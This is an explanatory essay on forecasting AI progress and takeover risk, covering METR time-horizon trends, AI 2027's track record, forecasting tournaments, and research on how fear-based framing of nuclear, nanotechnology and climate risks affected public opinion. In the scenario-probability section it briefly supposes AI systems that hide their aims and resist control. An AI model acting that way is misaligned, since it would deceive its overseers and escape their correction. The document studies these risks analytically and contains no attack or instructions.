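*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Both estimates are for tasks with checkable answers. Twelve months contain 3.3 doublings, a tenfold increase, so the trend would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks, in November 2027. The formula is not evidence that the trend will continue. Using it to forecast assumes that chips, money and better training methods will keep arriving at the recent pace.

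### Why the old and new numbers don't quite fit

Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would have reached about 47 hours. Because the difference compounds, over the next two years the horizon would grow 52-fold if it doubled every 4.2 months and 102-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months.

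The two endpoints come from different sets of tasks, so a rate calculated from them is not very meaningful. METR's update adds more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR needed longer tasks because the best models could already complete nearly all the old ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

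An earlier revision shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set by 34% and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which implies growth of about 6.9-fold a year rather than 4.6-fold. The estimated doubling time over the full period since 2019 hardly changed.

Estimates of the growth rate are still steadier than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that equals only about four months of progress. Whether 27 hours is exactly right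 is therefore less of a concern than whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. That bias could distort the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could not test for it.

A tenfold increase in task length also isn't equally hard at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This is a reason not to treat the early part of METR's line as proof of steady progress. It applies less to the part after March 2025, which lies above the 2-to-30-minute range.

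The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such projections with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimated from general benchmark scores that the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, at 80% reliability. That was 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data and 177 times the roughly 9 minutes implied by Google's. Critics replied that some internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead. Those replies could account for some of the gap, but it is very large. METR's own open-ended tests point in the same direction. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

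### How to work out a scenario's probability

A scenario has no past trend to extrapolate, so its estimated probability depends on how its parts combine. If an AI takeover required five events, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. If there were instead five independent routes to a takeover, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

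A sceptic who lists everything that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen tends to estimate a low probability, while a worrier who lists all the ways one could happen tends to estimate a high one, even if both do the arithmetic correctly. A detailed story such as *AI 2027* describes a single route, so each extra detail makes that exact story less likely, even if it makes the story more convincing. A critic who shows that one step in the story is implausible has therefore cast doubt only on that route, and catastrophe could still come about in other ways.

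The claim that the routes are independent also needs evidence. If the five 10% routes share a cause, so that either all of them happen or none does, the chance of at least one happening is only 10%. If no two can happen together, it is 50%. Routes to an AI takeover probably do share causes, since a system that hides its aims would be dangerous in several ways at once. Dependence also matters for necessary steps. If five steps each have an 80% chance when considered separately, the chance that all five happen could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

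Small changes to the inputs can affect the estimate more than anything else. If there are five independent routes, and each needs five steps that each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 86%. If each step has a 60% chance, the total is 33%. Nobody has measured any of these percentages for an AI takeover, so the arithmetic is most useful for finding out where two people disagree.

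Scoring such a forecast is also difficult. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 41% to an event that happens scores 0.35, and one who gives 33% scores 0.45. Researchers need dozens of questions to judge which of them forecasts well, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction. Researchers can instead check a scenario's early, dated steps, but accuracy on those is weak evidence that the predicted ending is right. For example, a correct forecast of an AI company's revenue doesn't test whether its systems will resist control.

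### Adoption as the speed limit

In their normal-technology view, Narayanan and Kapoor predict how quickly AI capabilities will change everyday life, whereas METR measures what a model can do in a test. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the pace of that change to depend on how quickly people adopt AI, and they expect adoption to take decades in uses where mistakes can kill people.

Suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. An AI that made discovery instant would cut the total from ten years to seven, but testing would remain a bottleneck. Even a much better AI would not reduce the total further unless someone also found a way to shorten the tests. In the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against judging adoption by the number of users. They cited a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024,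 but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Kapoor and colleagues restated the argument in November 2026 while announcing a new research organisation. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still see adoption as the bottleneck. They also criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Since they expect rapid improvement, a capable new model does not refute their view. Narayanan and Kapoor had also told readers who found their thesis more convincing after GPT-5 that a disappointing model does not support it.

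They now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and want to measure it. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. They see a "growing chasm" between such work and tasks that a computer can check. If that chasm persists, METR's line will give too early a date for when AI can replace researchers.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, objects that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, only better. If it will, the blogger argues, no jobs will be left for humans. That may be correct about the destination, but Narayanan and Kapoor are making a claim about speed. A system able to run a hospital would still need a hospital willing to let it. The anonymous blogger has a better point about the burden of proof. After so many failed predictions about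 what AI could never do, anyone who names a permanent limit should explain it.

Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attributes the essay's popularity to people wanting it to be true. Even if that explains its popularity, it isn't a reason to think the essay is false.

Adoption has also been fast in at least one industry, software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had annualized revenue of $500 million in September 2025. By the following spring, that figure had passed $2.5 billion, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Programmers can install a tool in minutes and test its output immediately, so software may be the exception that Narayanan and Kapoor's theory allows for. But the exception is awkward for the theory because AI companies also use software to build better AI.

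Most of the evidence for that feedback loop is not public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot yet check the estimate. If it is right, one company is moving faster than the adoption argument would suggest for society at large.

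### What Schmidt and Cohen expected by 2025

Many of the predictions in *The New Digital Age* have no deadline. Schmidt and Cohen describe a morning of household gadgets "a few decades from now", and they never say when machines will cut hair. A handful of predictions do have dates, and Schmidt made two bolder dated predictions in speeches and posts the year the book came out.

| Prediction from 2013 | Due | Result |
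|---|---|---|
| Most of the world's 8 billion people will be online | 2025 | Right: about 6 billion were |
| Most people will reach unfiltered information on a handheld device | 2025 | Half right: most have the device, but many have filtered access |
| A computer will be 64 times faster than in 2013 | 2025 | Wrong for ordinary computers |
| Data through fibre-optic cables will double about every nine months | Ongoing | Wrong |
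| Online identities will outnumber people | About 2023 | Right, counting accounts |
| Everyone on Earth will be connected (Schmidt) | 2020 | Wrong: about three in five people were |
| Government censorship could end (Schmidt) | About 2023 | Wrong |

The book predicted that "most of the projected eight billion people" would be online by 2025, though people often remember it as predicting that everyone would be. Its forecast was good. About 2.7 billion people used the internet in 2013, and roughly 250 million more were joining each year. At that rate, 5.7 billion would be online in 2025. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that collects such figures, estimated the actual number at about 6 billion. Schmidt's claim that everyone would be online would have required annual growth to more than double, and the last and poorest users to join as easily as the first.

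The computer forecast failed even though it used a famous trend. Schmidt and Cohen wrote that chips double in speed every 18 months, which would make them 256 times faster after twelve years, but their forecast of 64 times faster matches a doubling every two years. More importantly, the well-established trend concerned the number of transistors on a chip, and the speed of ordinary processors had stopped keeping up with it years before the book came out. A typical laptop is now several times faster than in 2013, although specialised AI chips have improved far more. Schmidt and Cohen's cable forecast implied a 65,000-fold increase over the same period, and commercial cables have fallen far short of that.

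The worst errors were in political forecasts. More than a billion people in China use the internet through state filters, so the spread of phones did not bring the unfiltered information that Schmidt and Cohen expected. They used data to project the number of users, but only assumed that governments would let those users read freely.

### Kokotajlo's two stories

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, made a more successful forecast in *What 2026 Looks Like*. He published this year-by-year story in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected chatbots to become popular, companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model, and useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026. These predictions were close to what happened, though the assistants came somewhat earlier. He also expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation,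 in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

His social forecasts were less accurate. In his story, AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate ideological territories. Online politics is bitterly divided, but most people in Western countries still use the same few platforms. Overall, the story is evidence that scenarios are not always less accurate than trend lines. Kokotajlo built much of it by extending trends in the size and cost of models, then asking what people would do with them.

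*AI 2027* made more ambitious predictions, and progress in its first year was slower than it forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75% as more data came in. At 75%, events that take a year in the story take 16 months in reality.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
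|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leader's advantage over its closest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The score depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so averaging over all 15 raises the early score from 65% to 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore averaged over categories, which gave the lower score. The group had also published an incorrect graph of coding horizons. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as the group's model implied. Another limit is that the group published the story's predictions for mid-2025 only a few months ahead, in April 2025.

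The group's model predicted a coding horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80% reliability for the end of 2026. Progress has been slower than that. Naam's generous estimate of 26.7 hours in September would grow to about 58 hours by the end of December if it doubled every 3.6 months. METR's latest figure of 27 hours is for new tasks and the easier 50% standard, which makes the shortfall look larger. The scenario's political predictions are also off. It has China starting to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and pool it around one company, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot still compete.

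Yet the group now thinks AI is ahead of the story's schedule on the point that matters most to its plot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to calculate that AI is speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

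A surprise at the 4% level means that the model was missing something, METR's estimate is too high, or something unlikely happened. The redactions make it hard to tell which. The forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025 and have moved them earlier since. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but it lets critics and admirers cite whichever version suits them, so a fair record has to include the date each forecast was made.

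### Forecasting tournaments

A tournament avoids some of these problems because many people answer the same questions and an outsider scores them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, gathered 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers.

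Superforecasters and specialists both badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. On the Brier scale, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25, those forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84. Across this question and three about AI test scores, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

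The same forecasters were too hopeful about climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Software improved faster than they expected, while equipment that someone had to build, finance and connect improved more slowly.

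Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy, and there was weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. The choice of questions somewhat favored the rules, since many concerned slow-moving numbers or unlikely events that did not occur. The rules would have less of an advantage on questions about sudden breakthroughs.

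A survey of forecasts for AI in 2025, analysed by the research group Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, produced a more mixed result. Respondents expected the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Todd's own trend-based forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low. Company leaders slightly overestimated the pace, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18.

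Cotra's record shows that even a clear numerical forecast can be hard to grade. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth looked faster, then decided in March that 24 was much too low. The January forecast looks very accurate against METR's figure of 27 hours on the new tasks. But Naam's reconstruction puts the horizon at 26.7 hours even at 80% reliability, which suggests that Cotra was right in March.

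### Capability and social effects

Separate scores for capability and social effects show a pattern that a single mark for each text would hide.

| Forecast | Capability | Social effects |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Digital Age* (2013) | Too fast on processors and cables | Right on internet access, wrong on censorship |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) | Mostly right, sometimes too slow | Overestimated the division of the internet |
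| 2022 tournament | Much too slow on AI | Few answers so far |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Somewhat too fast in 2025 | Right on revenue, wrong so far on China |
| *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) | Few dated claims | Plausible so far, but too early to grade |

The 20 months of slow change in hospitals in the last row cannot confirm Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they predict slow change over decades, although a sudden transformation could have refuted it. Their most testable claims are that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. One strong experiment could refute either claim, but neither has a deadline after which it could be counted as correct.

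Revenue is the easiest social measure for forecasters to check, but it may mislead them about the others. Companies can buy access to AI long before they reorganise their work around it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example of electricity, measuring revenue is like counting the motors that factory owners have bought, which shows little about whether anyone has rebuilt the factory.

### Method or outlook?

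Hopeful and fearful people have erred in the same direction, so hopefulness does not explain the errors. AI company leaders, who mostly promise benefits, and Kokotajlo's group, who warn of disaster, both expected AI to improve slightly faster than it did. The tournament's forecasters expected too little from AI and too much from climate technology, so general optimism or pessimism about technology cannot explain their mistakes either.

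A forecast's method explains its accuracy better than its framing does. Schmidt and Cohen did well when they extended the trend in the number of internet users, and Schmidt did badly when he relied instead on a hope that everyone would join. In the tournament, a simple trend rule matched or beat thoughtful people. But extending a trend helps only if it tracks the right quantity. Schmidt and Cohen extended the trend in processor speed when the reliable trend was in the number of transistors, and METR's critics think that people who extend time horizons are making a similar mistake about real work.

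A forecast's accuracy seems to depend at least as much on what is being predicted as on the method. Forecasters have past figures for test scores, user numbers and revenue, and their predictions of these have usually been off by months or by a modest multiple. Censorship and state control of industry depend on choices by a few powerful people, which no growth curve predicted. An AI takeover scenario combines both kinds of claim with a third, about how an AI system will behave once nobody can correct it, for which there are no past cases.

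Accuracy over a few years gives little help in choosing between hopeful and fearful views of the long run. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of catastrophe by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. The institute will learn more when the next batch of questions comes due in 2030. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a newer panel in which the same people predict both METR's time horizons and AI's effect on society by 2040. That will let researchers check whether people who forecast capability well also forecast its consequences well.

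## What does research on earlier risks show about framing?

Researchers have had only a few years to study how forecasts about AI influence audiences, but they have studied hopeful and frightening accounts of nuclear power, nuclear war, nanotechnology and climate change for much longer. Frightening accounts usually got attention and sometimes changed opinions, but they were much less effective at getting people to do anything difficult.

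### Nuclear power before and after the accidents

In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced four decades of American news reports, cartoons and opinion columns about nuclear power. At first, journalists relied almost entirely on a "progress" frame, in which reactors stood for economic development. Rival frames spread in the 1970s. In the "public accountability" frame, the fault lay with companies that profited from reactors and answered to nobody. In the "runaway technology" frame, nuclear power was something people had released and could no longer control, much like AI in a takeover scenario.

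In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Journalists mostly used two frames to explain the accident, accountability and runaway technology, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Reporters then looked for construction flaws and bad management at other plants. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster strengthened both frames. Public support for building reactors fell over the same period.

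Gamson and Modigliani did not claim that the coverage caused the fall. They thought people combine what they read with their own experience and conversations, and that journalists respond to what the public already believes. An accident would also have worried people however journalists described it, so frames and opinion may have changed together because events influenced both. Similar events led to very different levels of protest across countries, partly because some political systems gave opponents more openings than others.

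The two critical frames also implied different public responses. People who blame a company can demand inspections or new managers, while those who think a technology has already escaped control have less reason to demand anything. Gamson and Modigliani noticed some fatalism in the runaway frame.

### A film about nuclear war

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a nuclear freeze (a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons) organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over, while supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that it would.

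Both sides overestimated the effect of the film *The Day After*. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the evening broadcast. They also tracked messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform views of armaments or nuclear war, and no new movement formed. The one surprising change helped President Reagan, because some of the public rallied round the flag.

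The film could have raised support for a freeze only a little, because that support was already high. Overpeck notes that by 1982 it was as high as eight in ten in polls. About as many people doubted that the Soviet Union would honour a freeze, and a film about the horror of nuclear war gave them no reason to trust the Soviets more.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed people about more than policy, two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more on respondents' minds. They thought they were less likely to survive one and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activity, especially if they had watched the film.

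Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute partly to the publicity. Other news could also have contributed, such as the Soviet negotiators' walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Crossen and colleagues looked at policy views and actual messages, while Schofield and Pavelchak looked at feelings and intentions. A film can make an issue more prominent without changing what people want done about it, and people who intend to act may not follow through.

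Fiske's (1986) wider review, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, drew on more than 50 studies going back to 1945 and found the same gap between belief and action. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average. About 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s, and 77% supported a mutual freeze. But most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and most took no action on it, such as writing letters, signing petitions or giving money.

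Fiske found no evidence that people expected their actions to make a difference. This might explain why they did nothing, but she also pointed out that most people do little in politics beyond voting, whatever the issue. Their inaction therefore doesn't prove that fear had paralysed them.

Official reassurance does not seem to have worked well either. In the early 1980s a Defense Department official, Thomas K. Jones, recommended ditches covered with doors and dirt, and said that with enough shovels "everyone is going to make it". Overpeck calls the remark infamous.

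The film may have affected Reagan more than any other viewer. He saw it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that it helped to shift American strategy in the cold war. The diary is good evidence of Reagan's mood but much weaker evidence about his policy. In the month of the broadcast, Soviet forces also nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack, which gave him a separate reason to reconsider strategy. Still, a survey of ordinary viewers could not have detected the film's effect on Reagan, if it had one.

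### Nanotechnology and the reader's own values

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, had no history of destruction like that of nuclear weapons, which had destroyed two cities before Americans began to argue about them. In 2000 the US government promoted its new nanotechnology research programme as leading to "the next industrial revolution". The same year Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in the *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that self-copying machines, engineered organisms and intelligent robots could escape human control. He urged scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

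Governments kept funding nanotechnology. The self-copying machines never appeared, and the benefits arrived bit by bit, for example in the fatty nanoparticles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Most people heard little of the argument, so nanotechnology was useful for studying how people form a first opinion.

The political scientist Michael Cobb (2005) ran a framing experiment on nanotechnology in a national telephone survey of about 1,500 Americans. Descriptions that stressed different risks and benefits changed opinions, though mostly by modest amounts. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) then tested the effect of balanced information in an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans. Some participants received almost no information about nanotechnology, while others read the same short account of its possible benefits and risks.

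Among people who had not read the account, those who valued free markets and traditional authority gave much the same answers as those who valued equality and collective action. Among people who had read it, about 86% of the first group thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with about 23% of the second. Both groups had read the same facts, so the difference came from their existing outlooks.

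James Druckman and Toby Bolsen (2011) found a similar pattern in an exit poll that asked roughly 600 voters near Chicago about carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food. Adding facts to a frame did not make it more persuasive. Once people had formed an opinion, they also tended to treat new facts as support for it, even when the facts were neutral. More evidence may therefore fail to bring hopeful and fearful readers together.

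Despite these results, framing can still affect how people see a risk, particularly when the subject is new. Otieno, Spada and Renkl (2013), in *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning*, gave 91 German students the same article about the Asian ladybug, an invasive insect. They changed only the headline, opening and ending, which were about invasive species in general. Students who read a dramatic, emotional or personal version saw the ladybug as a greater risk and felt more negative about it than those who read a neutral one. They also learned more, but what they learned was less balanced. The sample was small, but the design isolates the effect of framing unusually well because the information about the ladybug never changed.

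### How well does fear persuade?

Health researchers have the most evidence on frightening messages, or "fear appeals". Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined experiments with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They measured each effect as

d = (average score with the frightening message − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores for attitudes, intentions and behaviour vary. The comparison groups saw a less frightening message or no message. A positive d means that people moved towards what the message recommended.

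| Messages compared | Average d | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals against their comparison groups | 0.29 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-off action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |
| High fear against moderate fear | −0.05 | 21 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.29 means that the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The effect is real but modest, and more fear did not increase it. This fits the attitude formula, in which making a terrible outcome sound even worse achieves little.

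Efficacy is the belief that one can take a recommended action against a threat and that the action will help. For a vaccine, this means believing that one can get the injection and that it prevents the disease. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked about twice as well when they included a statement about efficacy, but still worked without one.

The messages that mentioned efficacy may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that efficacy made the difference. Experiments that varied efficacy directly had mixed results. In one by Wong and Cappella (2009), the effect was −0.01 with low efficacy and 0.81 with high efficacy. In a much smaller experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues (2009), it was 0.59 without an efficacy message and 0.52 with one.

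Messages that stressed only how severe a danger was improved attitudes and intentions but had no reliable effect on behaviour. Behaviour changed when messages also stressed the reader's own risk. A detailed description of human extinction conveys severity, but readers may still not feel that the danger applies to them.

Researchers still disagree about whether fear is worth using. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) describes opponents who argue that fear makes people defensive and works only in very rare cases. The average effect across the 248 samples analyzed by Tannenbaum and colleagues is evidence against the claim that it rarely works, and they found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. Individual messages can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* (2017) cites an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which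 pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

It is less clear whether fear appeals change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It compared tetanus information with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

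### Gloomy messages about the climate

A vaccine protects the person who gets it, but no one can stop climate change alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a literary passage.

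The gloomy message raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach. Its effect on belief in climate change was much smaller. The most effective approach for that, which made climate change seem closer in time and place, raised belief by only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Average belief was already about 86, so it had little room to rise. Among people who started with low to moderate belief, the gloomy message appeared to reduce support for climate policies.

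To measure effort, Vlasceanu and colleagues asked participants to search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The team paid for one real tree per completed page, up to eight. People who had seen the gloomy message completed fewer pages than the control group.

Either discouragement or tiredness could explain the drop in tree planting. The approaches that reduced it were also the ones that took longest, and the number task always came last. Some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for time, so tiredness may not explain them all. Sharing was measured only as a stated intention, and clicking "yes" takes almost no effort. The result is good evidence that gloom helps a message spread, but weaker evidence that it makes people give up.

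People with experience in the field cannot reliably predict which messages will work. In a linked study, academics predicted effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports that telling people their carbon footprint, a method that major environmental agencies promote, did not motivate them to change their behaviour.

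### Making a distant risk feel close

In 2026, two research teams published studies that used AI to make an unfamiliar future more personal. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,654 American parents. Each parent read about two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some read a factual report, some a letter from an unnamed person in the future, and some a letter that appeared to come from their own child.

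The letters increased empathy with people living in 2050 but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy. On a seven-point scale, the child's letter changed support by −0.05 points compared with the report (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). It raised the share of parents who donated a small bonus to charity by 4 percentage points, but the interval ran from −2 to 10. Parents who read either letter also rated the good future as less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's.

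Powdthavee and colleagues complicated the comparison by keeping only parents who had opened both futures, which left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If the parents who finished the letters cared more about the climate, this selection would have made the letters look more effective, so it is unlikely to explain why the letters failed.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people to help write a story about how an event would affect them. Participants described their circumstances, and an AI system wrote the opening. They then continued the story for about six minutes while the system suggested phrases. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story had the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training. In the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's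 daily life.

The researchers compared these participants with people who read an expert-written story on the same issue and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, the same unit as d.

| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
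| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed attitudes strongly only for satellites. So a risk can feel close without changing what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. But they also replaced the two attitude questions from the first experiment with seven more sensitive ones, which may explain part of the difference.

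Another explanation is that framing has less effect on people who already know the subject. In the science-funding experiment, attitudes changed among people who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest. That could also help explain why the letters failed, since most American parents have already heard a great deal about climate change.

### Which findings should apply to AI?

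The finding about prior values should carry over to AI most easily, because it doesn't depend on people having experienced the danger. The readers in Kahan and colleagues' study divided over nanotechnology even though most of them had barely heard of it. Readers of an AI takeover scenario may likewise divide according to what they already think about companies, governments and progress, although the nanotechnology studies can't show which of these will matter most.

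Efficacy should matter for AI too, but health studies are a poor guide to how much, because individuals can't protect themselves from an AI takeover as they can from a disease by getting vaccinated. Readers have to believe that a letter or petition could influence companies and governments. Fiske found that people who feared nuclear war lacked this kind of belief. Campaigning also takes repeated effort, and fear appeals work less well for repeated actions. Readers who accept a prediction of nearly certain disaster may conclude that writing to a representative is pointless. Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid this problem by making their prediction conditional on someone building superintelligence, which leaves readers something to prevent.

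The gap between easy and demanding responses is also likely to carry over to AI, since it appeared in research on nuclear war, vaccines and climate change. Researchers can test this directly with experiments on messages about AI.

The history of nuclear power is harder to apply, because opinion shifted after accidents that people watched on the news. People who have lived through extreme weather also report stronger belief in climate change, as Ashkinaze and colleagues note. Someone who has lost work to AI can judge a warning about jobs from experience, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Personal stories might partly make up for that lack of experience among people new to the subject. A serious AI accident could have a larger effect, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but only if the public saw it as a loss of control rather than an ordinary software failure.

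## Do takeover warnings distract from present harms?

Frightening messages about nuclear war and climate change drew attention more reliably than they produced action. Critics of AI takeover warnings mostly accept that the warnings draw attention, but object that they draw it away from present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.

### The critics' argument

The complaint became common in mid-2023. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price quotes this line to attack it in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

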